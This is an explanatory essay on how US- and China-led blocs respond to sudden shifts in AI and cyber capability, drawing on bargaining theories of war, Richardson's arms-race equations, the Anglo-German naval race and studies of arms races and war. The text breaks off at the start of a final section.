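# How rival blocs respond to sudden shifts in relative AI and cyber capability

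## What is a sudden shift in AI or cyber capability, and how can a rival respond?

A sudden shift is a change in relative capability between two rivals that happens faster than the side losing ground can match it or adjust its policy. The capabilities discussed here are artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber capability, which is the ability to break into, disrupt and defend computers. The two are linked because the most advanced AI models can now find and exploit software flaws. The rivals are blocs, each consisting of a state, its allies and the companies under its jurisdiction. In 2026 the two blocs that matter most are those of the United States and China.

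A shift can occur when the side ahead (the leader) pulls away or the side behind (the laggard) catches up. The leader pulled away in April 2026, when two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, raising worries in Silicon Valley that China was catching up. Analysts thought the model could put China within "weeks" of the United States, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

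### Size, speed, duration and visibility

People who discuss "the gap" between two rivals usually conflate its size, how fast it is changing, how long each side expects it to last, and whether the side losing ground can see it. These can vary separately. The United States has had many more aircraft carriers than China for decades, but this large gap is not a shift because both sides have long since planned around it.

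The political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a larger expected shift gives a declining state a stronger reason to act now, because it would have to concede more later to avoid a war. A small shift can have the same effect if it takes the rival past a military threshold, most obviously a first nuclear weapon.

In Levy's account, the speed of a rival's rise matters for two reasons. Leaders who cannot tell how far the rival will rise use its speed as a clue. A fast rise also leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement, which makes force more likely.

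The expected duration of a shift can outweigh both. Germany rearmed quickly in the mid-1930s, but British leaders expected its advantage to be temporary, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement. With AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that America's rivals may expect to catch up eventually, in which case they need reassurance only for a while. It also considers the possibility that a small lead grows into a much larger one. Which of these a government expects probably matters more than the current size of the gap.

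A state's response also depends on whether it can see its rival's investment. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, if a state can see its rival's investment perfectly, it deters that investment by threatening preventive war, and peace holds. If the investment may go unnoticed, the rival is tempted to present the finished capability as a fait accompli. The other state knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. If this result applies to AI, secrecy about a project is itself dangerous. It may not fully apply, because nuclear weapons on both sides make a threat of war between the United States and China less believable.

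### Why AI and cyber capability are hard to count

Ships are easier to judge on all these points. The naval powers that met in Washington in 1921 and 1922 could agree on a ratio of battleship tonnage because a battleship takes years to build and each navy could count the others' ships. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

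A shift is hard to assess partly because private companies build the frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, and a rival has to guess how much of a company's capability the state could use. It may guess too high. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, which Chinese military researchers treated as an extension of American state power. Such a guess has some basis, since the US government has since made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. Companies also don't release some of their strongest models, and published comparisons leave those out.

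Software can also be copied. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, fit on a handful of disks, and a thief who has the chips to run the model gains its full capability. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Rivals don't need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and run it. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them, and AISI stresses that the developer can never undo the release.

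Testers disagree about how capable a model is even when they can test it directly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on benchmarks with public test data, and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private data. This is probably because developers train, knowingly or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

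Cyber capability is even harder to count, because much of it consists of secrets. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare a repair. An attacker who knows of one can get into systems even if their owners have installed every update. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, used four of them in Microsoft Windows. A state cannot display such a weapon publicly, because the software's maker would then look for the flaw and fix it.

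Fixing a software flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the update. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. The flaws were no longer zero-days, because Firefox's developers already had the fix.

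### The gap in December 2026

In December 2026, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American model on general tests. The gap was wider in cyber attack, probably four to seven months.

The first figure comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, so China led in open-weight models by about three months.

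The 93-day lag depends partly on when it was measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days over the next 29, though neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next release, then drops. Raschka also counts only open-weight Chinese models and public American ones, so a strong closed Chinese model would shorten the national gap and an unreleased American one would lengthen it. The American lead varies by company. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that in October the Chinese model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index.

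Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models vary with the measure used. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier across five domains. That same month, Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. This doesn't necessarily mean parity, because the finding measures the gap in score rather than in months, and a small difference in score can take months to close.

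The gap also depends on which skill is tested. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, both of them Chinese, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. That analysis did not cover Kimi K3, the model behind the talk of "weeks". On 23 July, three days after Shen's report, the British and American testers published a much less favourable assessment of it, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32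 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. AISI interprets this to mean that the gap has broadly held while the level of openly available capability has risen. That level matters more than the gap to a hospital or a power company.

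### From doing nothing to armed attack

A state that sees a rival pull ahead or catch up can do nothing, strengthen its defences, imitate the rival, restrict trade, negotiate, sabotage or attack. These responses are listed roughly from least to most dangerous for the rival. Negotiation is an exception. It harms nobody, but it is listed among the coercive steps because governments so often use those steps to get a rival to negotiate. Trade restrictions, sabotage and armed attack are all escalation, meaning any step that increases the harm or danger to the rival.

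Even a great power can choose to do nothing. In one of Levy's examples, Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight. A rival can also strengthen its defences by repairing software, hardening networks and finding allies. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download the same ability without safeguards.

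A bloc can imitate a rival by building the same capability from published research, hired staff, or downloaded or stolen model weights. It can also restrict trade. The United States has relied heavily on this, and has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The two sides can negotiate limits on what each may build or use, though they usually need verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. A bloc can also covertly sabotage a rival's programme, as Stuxnet did.

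These responses take very different amounts of time. A company can patch its network in weeks, while the first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons ran from November 1969 to May 1972. A lead of three to seven months may disappear before a treaty or a chip embargo takes effect. A trailing bloc that expects this loses little by waiting for its own next model, but waiting is the worst response if an early lead helps the leader pull further ahead.

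An armed attack on a rival can be preventive or preemptive. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Levy's account, it wants a war now because it fears a worse one later. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the rival is about to strike, and in Levy's account it does not want war but feels that it has no choice. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have struck first. Bombing a data centre to stop the training of an AI model would be preventive. The case for it would depend on a forecast that the rival would grow stronger, and on doubt that the rival would then keep its promises, which theorists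 call the commitment problem.

Much milder steps can also alarm a rival. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. The best-known account of the idea is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits him with explaining how states with compatible basic aims can still end up competing or at war. Missile defence, for example, is meant to protect a state, but a perfect shield would also let that state fire its own missiles without fear of retaliation. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could provide such a shield, according to Rendall and colleagues.

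Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction difficult in cyberspace. The same model can find flaws for engineers to repair or for intruders to exploit, and an outsider can seldom tell which use its owner intends.

Governments rarely choose one response and stay with it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972 but kept fitting more warheads to each missile. In the decade before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States used sanctions, sabotage and talks. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers a rationale for such mixtures. It models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is friendly. A hostile riser may pretend to cooperate until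 it is strong. Limited containment, short of war, reduces the incentive to pretend, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the shift is large. The drawback is some competition between states that had no real quarrel. Much also depends on whether the rival recognises the containment as limited, and Beijing may not see a chip embargo that way even if Washington does.

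## Why might a shift in power lead to war when both sides would lose by it?

War destroys lives and money, and often part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that take the damage into account sometimes still fail to reach such a deal. He gave two main reasons. Governments hide what they know about their own strength. They also cannot bind themselves to keep a promise once they have grown stronger, which makes sudden shifts in power dangerous.

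### The bargain that war throws away

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. Either can fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight. The range of such splits is $40 wide, which equals their combined cost of fighting.

The same holds for states with unequal chances of winning. Suppose the stake is worth 1, state A wins a war with probability p, and A and B lose cA and cB by fighting. A expects p − cA from war and B expects 1 − p − cB, so both gain from any agreement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range exists however unequal the odds are. A weaker state can only demand a smaller share. On this reasoning, a shift in power should change the split without causing a war.

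The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the stake. Fearon thought that governments could nearly always get round an indivisible stake by taking turns or compensating each other in some other way. Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that a war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that does both sides great harm, and that they could hold the same lottery without fighting. They don't because the loser would have no reason to hand over the prize.

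### Secrets and bluffs

The range can disappear if each side overrates its chances. Two players who were both certain of winning the $100 would both hold out for $80. States could correct this mistake by comparing what they know, but Fearon points out that a state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and may lose the military benefit of its real strength by revealing it.

Japan faced this difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own largely untested army had improved. They could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast,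 and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government that holds a zero-day vulnerability faces much the same problem, because proving that it has one could help the rival fix it.

Warnings fail for a similar reason. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. A warning is convincing only if a bluffer would be afraid to give it. Mobilising troops meets that test, but it also makes war more likely.

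It is less clear how often hidden strength causes wars. If it were a common cause, leaders who met a stubborn opponent would conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, and Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suggests that leaders may more often draw different conclusions from similar evidence. That seems likely with AI too, since estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from weeks to about eight months, even though anyone could test the Chinese models in question.

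Powell also objects that ignorance of a rival's aims can't fully explain war. If it did, a state that learned what its rival wanted would always prefer to concede it, because it would lose less by conceding than by fighting. But in 1939 the British government became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims as it grew more certain of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

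### Promises that a stronger state would break

A declining state could accept its decline if the rising state made enough concessions, and the rising state has good reason to make them because it does not want to be attacked while it is still weak. But it can concede only a limited amount now. It would have to promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to break the promise. Both sides can foresee this, so the offer fails. This commitment problem can lead to war even when the two sides understand each other and neither bears the other ill will.

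Fearon thinks a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. The usual explanation is that it fears a later attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, whether or not it ever attacked them. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War on its own.

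An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. In the $100 example, if striking first improves a player's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points compared with defending, at least one player would do better by attacking than by keeping to any peaceful split. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that continues to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first.

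His general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what is left to divide after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters. A rising state that takes twenty years to overtake its rival has twenty years to compensate it, and the shift in any one year may be small enough to bargain over.

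### How large must the shift be?

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift has to be to justify an attack. Each year, two states divide a stake worth 1. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p, and a war in any later year with probability p − D. The winner keeps the stake permanently. War has a one-time cost of c for the declining state, measured in units of one year's stake. Each year counts d times as much as the year before, so the whole present and future stake is worth 1/(1−d).

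If the declining state attacks now, it can expect:

p/(1−d) − c

If it waits, the most it can get this year is 1, when the rising state concedes everything. From next year the rising state will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is (p−D)/(1−d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + d × [(p−D)/(1−d) − c]

The declining state attacks when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

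dD/(1−d) > 1 − p + (1−d)c

The left side is the value of everything the declining state would lose through the shift. On the right, 1 − p is the difference between this year's full concession and the share the declining state's odds of winning would give it. The term (1−d)c is small because waiting only postpones a loss of c, the cost of a war, by a year. Next year the stronger rival will reduce its offer by c, knowing that the declining state would accept that loss to avoid fighting.

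With d = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the condition becomes 9D > 0.4 + 0.1c. If war costs one year's stake (c = 1), a fall of about 0.06 in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. The required fall rises to about 0.16 if war costs ten years' stake, and to 0.6, the state's entire chance of winning, if it costs fifty.

The two higher figures hold only if the stronger rival can go on to extort things that were never part of the dispute. With d = 0.9 the whole stake is worth only 10, so a state facing a war that costs 10 would rather give up everything in dispute than fight. If the rival can take no more than the stake, even the largest shift doesn't justify an attack once c reaches 5.

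The size of the shift needed to cause war depends on the states' patience as much as on their losses from fighting. If d is 0.99, the stake is worth 100, and a shift of about 0.01 is enough even when c = 50. Powell notes that a one-off loss becomes negligible for very patient states, and he prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction f of the stake in every year that follows. Very patient states then fight if D > f/(1−f). The shift must exceed about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the stake, and 0.5 if it destroys a third. If war destroys half, the required shift is 1, so even a state that is certain to win today would not attack.

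### What this implies between nuclear powers

A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of almost anything two governments could argue about. Under either version of the model, a nuclear-armed state that loses power to another should therefore accept a worse bargain rather than start a war, even if the shift is large. If the United States and China are rational in this sense, a lead in AI that only improves one side's bargaining position is no reason for either to start a nuclear war.

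Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. A government may lose little from sabotage itself, so the main danger is that it leads to something worse. A one-in-fifty chance of a war that would lose the government 50 years' stake is an expected loss of one year's stake. The government might accept that to prevent a large shift, particularly if it underestimates the risk.

The model is also less reassuring if the shift threatens nuclear deterrence. If AI allowed one side to destroy or block the other's missiles, the weaker side could lose much more than a share of what is in dispute, and a later war would harm it far more than its rival. The formula leaves this out because it uses the same c for both years. A higher c later strengthens the case for acting early, but acting early would still be disastrous because the rival's missiles would still work.

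Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the permanent expense harder to bear than the cost of one war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready to retaliate instantly, if it continued indefinitely, might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States did not attack and kept paying for deterrence.

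### Bargaining over power itself

So far D has been fixed, but states can also bargain over what makes them strong. Fearon points out that a rising state may give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too.

Concessions can also cause a shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them.

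Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory makes its owner stronger. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states never fight, because one side gives ground a little at a time and each further concession is no worse for it than war. Bargaining can fail when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gives up the only mountain pass. If the side making demands also sets the terms, very patient states may fight over a jump of any size. If the side giving ground sets them, it keeps more of the benefit of peace, and the states fight only if the jump is at least f/(1−f).

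AI offers examples of both kinds of concession. A government can allow chip exports in small amounts and stop if the buyer misuses the chips. The weights of a frontier model are more like the mountain pass, since whoever receives a copy gains the whole capability at once and cannot be made to give it back. Paid access through the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, so it is probably a safer concession than the weights.

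### When the investment is hidden

Debs and Monteiro also drop the assumption that D is fixed. In their model, a military programme strengthens a state only after a delay, during which its rival can attack, so a programme that the rival is sure to notice is not worth starting.

Secrecy can lead to war because a state can't be sure whether its rival is building weapons. If no state ever built weapons secretly, rivals would have no reason to attack on suspicion, and a state could then gain by building them. If rivals attacked at every suspicion, no state would build, and the attacks would fall on states that had built nothing. Neither pattern can last, so states sometimes build secretly and rivals sometimes attack on a guess. War becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the possible shift in power grows relative to the losses from a preventive war.

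Debs and Monteiro (2013) use the model in *What Caused the Iraq War?* to explain the American invasion of 2003. Washington could not be sure that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and it expected to lose little in a war. After invading, it found no nuclear weapons. A war with North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme, would have been much more damaging because North Korea could have used its conventional weapons against the United States and its allies.

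The political scientist David Lake objected that secrecy and broken promises are always present in world politics, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked one country and not the other. He put more weight on self-delusion in both Washington and Baghdad. Debs and Monteiro replied that these problems are more severe in some cases than in others, and that the model uses this variation to predict where war is more likely. That is a fair answer about likelihood, but it does not make individual wars predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

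Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it is training, so a government might attack an AI project by mistake. Openness about training could reduce that danger, even between nuclear powers that cannot credibly threaten war to stop a project they can see.

### Where AI strains the model

The formula assumes that both states know D. Nobody knows what a given lead in AI would be worth in a war, and developers may not know what their next model will be able to do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems, but his concerns about measurement also apply to states. He notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. He also proposes capping improvements in capability. Between states, a cap that both sides could check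 would limit D directly.

Uncertainty about D does not necessarily make a state more cautious. In the example above with c = 1, suppose the declining state's odds have a one-in-eight chance of falling from 0.6 to 0.1 and otherwise will not change. The average fall is about 0.06, which is just enough to justify an attack, although seven times out of eight the attack would be unnecessary. Waiting becomes more attractive if the state can learn more before the shift is complete, but with AI it may have only months to do so.

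An attack would also be unlikely to stop the shift. In the formula, the winner of a war keeps the stake permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. After the bombing of a data centre, the rival would still have its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its models, and it could rebuild, perhaps in secret and with more determination.

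An attack that only delays the shift is worth much less than one that stops it. If each side's yearly share follows its odds of winning and d = 0.9, delaying a permanent shift by one year saves a tenth of what stopping it would save, and a three-year delay saves about a quarter. A government considering an attack would have to weigh that saving against everything it would lose by attacking.

The formula also assumes that the shift is permanent. If a lead in AI is short-lived, the laggard has less reason to attack, but the leader now expects to decline and has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts. Reassuring the laggard that it will soon catch up may therefore worry the leader.

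Finally, Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a government with rivals at home, and finds that it may start a war that is bad for the country as a whole if winning would help it stay in power. With AI, private companies affect the balance of power because they often decide what to build and when to release it. A government will struggle to make a believable promise about a model that one of its companies has not finished training.

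## When does one side's gain start an arms race, and do arms races end in war?

A state that falls behind can also respond by building more weapons, and its rival may then build more too. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the best-known model of this process. In his model, a gain can either start a lasting race or provoke a response that soon fades.

### Richardson's equations

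Let x and y be the two sides' levels of arms. Richardson assumed that they change at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx represent each side's reaction to its rival's arms. The terms ax and by represent the burden of the arms a side already has, which makes it harder to pay for more. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. They are negative if the two sides are friendly.

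With positive grievances, the race settles if ab is greater than kl and otherwise grows without limit. Suppose the first side adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second side eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first side answers each of those with k/a units. If these two numbers multiply to less than 1, each round of building is smaller than the last.

With a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3, g = h = 2 and time in years, both sides settle at 10, where 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 0. If one side suddenly jumps to 20, the other builds up to about 12.4 over the next two years or so, while the first side cannot sustain its new level and cuts back. After ten years both are at about 10.7 and still falling.

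With k = l = 0.6, each side eventually adds 1.2 units of arms for every unit the other adds, so both keep growing without limit. Starting from 10, both sides double their arms in about three years and pass 60 in ten. If one side first jumps to 20, both reach about 75 in ten years.

The jump itself doesn't start a race in either example, but it can between states that are on good terms and react strongly to each other. If k and l stay at 0.6 but g = h = −2, two states that start at 10 each will disarm. They still disarm eventually if one of them jumps to 20, but if it jumps to 35 they both arm without limit, because their combined total is then above the tipping point of 40.

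A jump also has a lasting effect if it changes how the two sides feel about each other. In the stable example, if one side's grievance doubles to 4, that side settles at 16.25 and its rival at 13.75.

The model leaves out a lot. Its states react mechanically and never plan ahead, and a single number stands for all of a state's weapons. They also react immediately, though real governments take time to order and receive arms. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this time lag. If only the reaction to the rival is delayed, the condition for arms levels to settle stays the same.

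### Why some states react more strongly

Richardson didn't explain what makes k and l large. One answer comes from offence-defence theory, which Robert Jervis set out in his 1978 article on the security dilemma. He proposed asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, each round of spending can be smaller than the last, but if it is more, even states that want only safety will drive up each other's spending.

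It also matters whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a state that only wants safety can show this by buying defensive weapons, even when attack has the advantage.

One difficulty with the theory is that governments act on their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense, which may be wrong. Before 1914, Europe's general staffs expected rapid offensives to succeed, but machine guns and trenches gave defenders the advantage. Another difficulty is that many weapons can be used for both attack and defense.

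Charles Glaser, another theorist of the security dilemma, pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may deter aggression. The defence analyst Paul Scharre summarises this argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The danger is that the rival will respond in a way that leaves both sides poorer or less safe. Glaser thinks arming is sometimes still the best choice even if the rival will match it, but that restraint or arms control would sometimes serve the state better.

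In other accounts, the cause lies inside each country. Shipyards, armed services and politicians can gain from military spending, whatever the rival does. In Richardson's equations, this would raise the constant terms g or h rather than the reaction terms k or l. A rival that cut its own forces would then get few cuts in return.

### HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German race

Both foreign and domestic pressures drove the naval race between Britain and Germany. Under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, hoped this fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

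Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots. *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. This was a sudden gain for Britain, but it also devalued the older battleships in which Britain had a large lead, so Germany now had fewer ships to catch up with.

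Tirpitz had heard of the British plans in early 1905, and by autumn he had decided, without consulting the chancellor or the treasury, to match them. In May 1906 the German parliament agreed to fund two dreadnoughts, as ships of the new type became known, and an armoured cruiser each year. In 1908 it increased battleship building from three a year to four. As late as December 1907 the British Admiralty had proposed building fewer ships, but now the public was alarmed. In 1909 the Admiralty asked for six dreadnoughts, some ministers offered four, and the government eventually ordered eight.

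The race was also a heavy burden on Germany, whose national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. Tirpitz argued that Germany had invested too much to stop, and that the political coalition behind the navy might react unpredictably if it did. Chancellor Bülow could not raise the taxes to pay for the ships and resigned in 1909.

His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted an agreement with Britain. In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek one. Britain wanted Germany to cut its naval building substantially. Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a future European war and to support German claims to more colonies. The talks failed. Neutrality was a lot to ask in return for fewer ships, because if Germany had defeated France, it could have resumed building them.

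The race ended anyway when Germany gave priority to its army from 1912 and stopped trying to keep up in dreadnoughts. When war began in 1914, Germany had 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Britain's 29, short of Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* counts the race as one of many causes of the war, but not the main one. The race had helped bring Britain closer to France and Russia, but the crisis that led to war began in the Balkans, two years after Germany gave up the naval race.

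The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 succeeded where Haldane had failed. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, scrapped ships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. Battleships were easy to count, and all five countries wanted to save money after the First World War. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet safer for Japan. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so the American negotiators knew how low a ratio Japan would accept.

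But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the powers competed in those instead. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) asked whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars if both sides had been arming quickly. He fitted curves to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing, and combined the results into an index. He found that war followed 82% of the disputes with an arms race and 4% of the others.

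Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's index, which might have counted a build-up by one side alone as an arms race. Much of the evidence came from the two world wars, which he had split into many disputes between pairs of countries. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes of 1816 to 1970 and found a much smaller difference, which could easily have arisen by chance.

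*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested the link between arms races and escalation using several measures and sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant every time, and leaving out the contested world war cases made little difference. Miller (2025) looked at 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, counting those with at least 1,000 deaths as wars. He found a similar pattern, though he cautions that he is still refining his measure of build-ups.

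| Study | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | about a quarter | about an eighth |
| Sample, using Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the two most recent datasets, disputes were about three times as likely to become wars if both sides had been building up their forces. Even so, roughly three-quarters or more of the disputes with a mutual build-up did not become wars. In Miller's data, nine in ten wars began without a mutual build-up.

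States may arm because they already expect to fight, so these figures don't show that arming causes war. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 100 are so bitter that half end in war, and 4% of the other 900 end in war, whether or not both sides arm. Both sides arm in 40 of the bitter disputes and 45 of the milder ones. War then follows 26% of the disputes with a build-up and 7% of the rest. These rates are almost exactly what Sample found, even though arming has no effect in this example.

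In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Miller's comparison helps a little because all his pairs of states are rivals, but some rivalries are more bitter than others. Another weakness of these datasets is that they include only confrontations, so they leave out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting a confrontation.

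Some theorists think that an arms race can make war less likely. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that two nuclear powers with few weapons might each hope to destroy the other's arsenal in a first strike. With larger arsenals, enough weapons would survive for either side to retaliate. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that their result depends on doubtful assumptions about what would start or deter a nuclear attack. But Sample later found that the link between build-ups and war largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear deterrence may be the reason, but this is hard to test because major powers have fought few wars since then.

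The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1987) asked when arms races lead to war and when they replace it. He thought races in the number of weapons were more dangerous than races in their quality, because the burden of building more weapons keeps growing. He also thought the danger was greatest early on, before the two sides had adjusted to each other. AI competition is partly a race in quality, which makes it less dangerous on his view, but each new generation of models also needs more chips and power than the last, so the burden grows as it does in a race in numbers.

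### Is AI competition an arms race?

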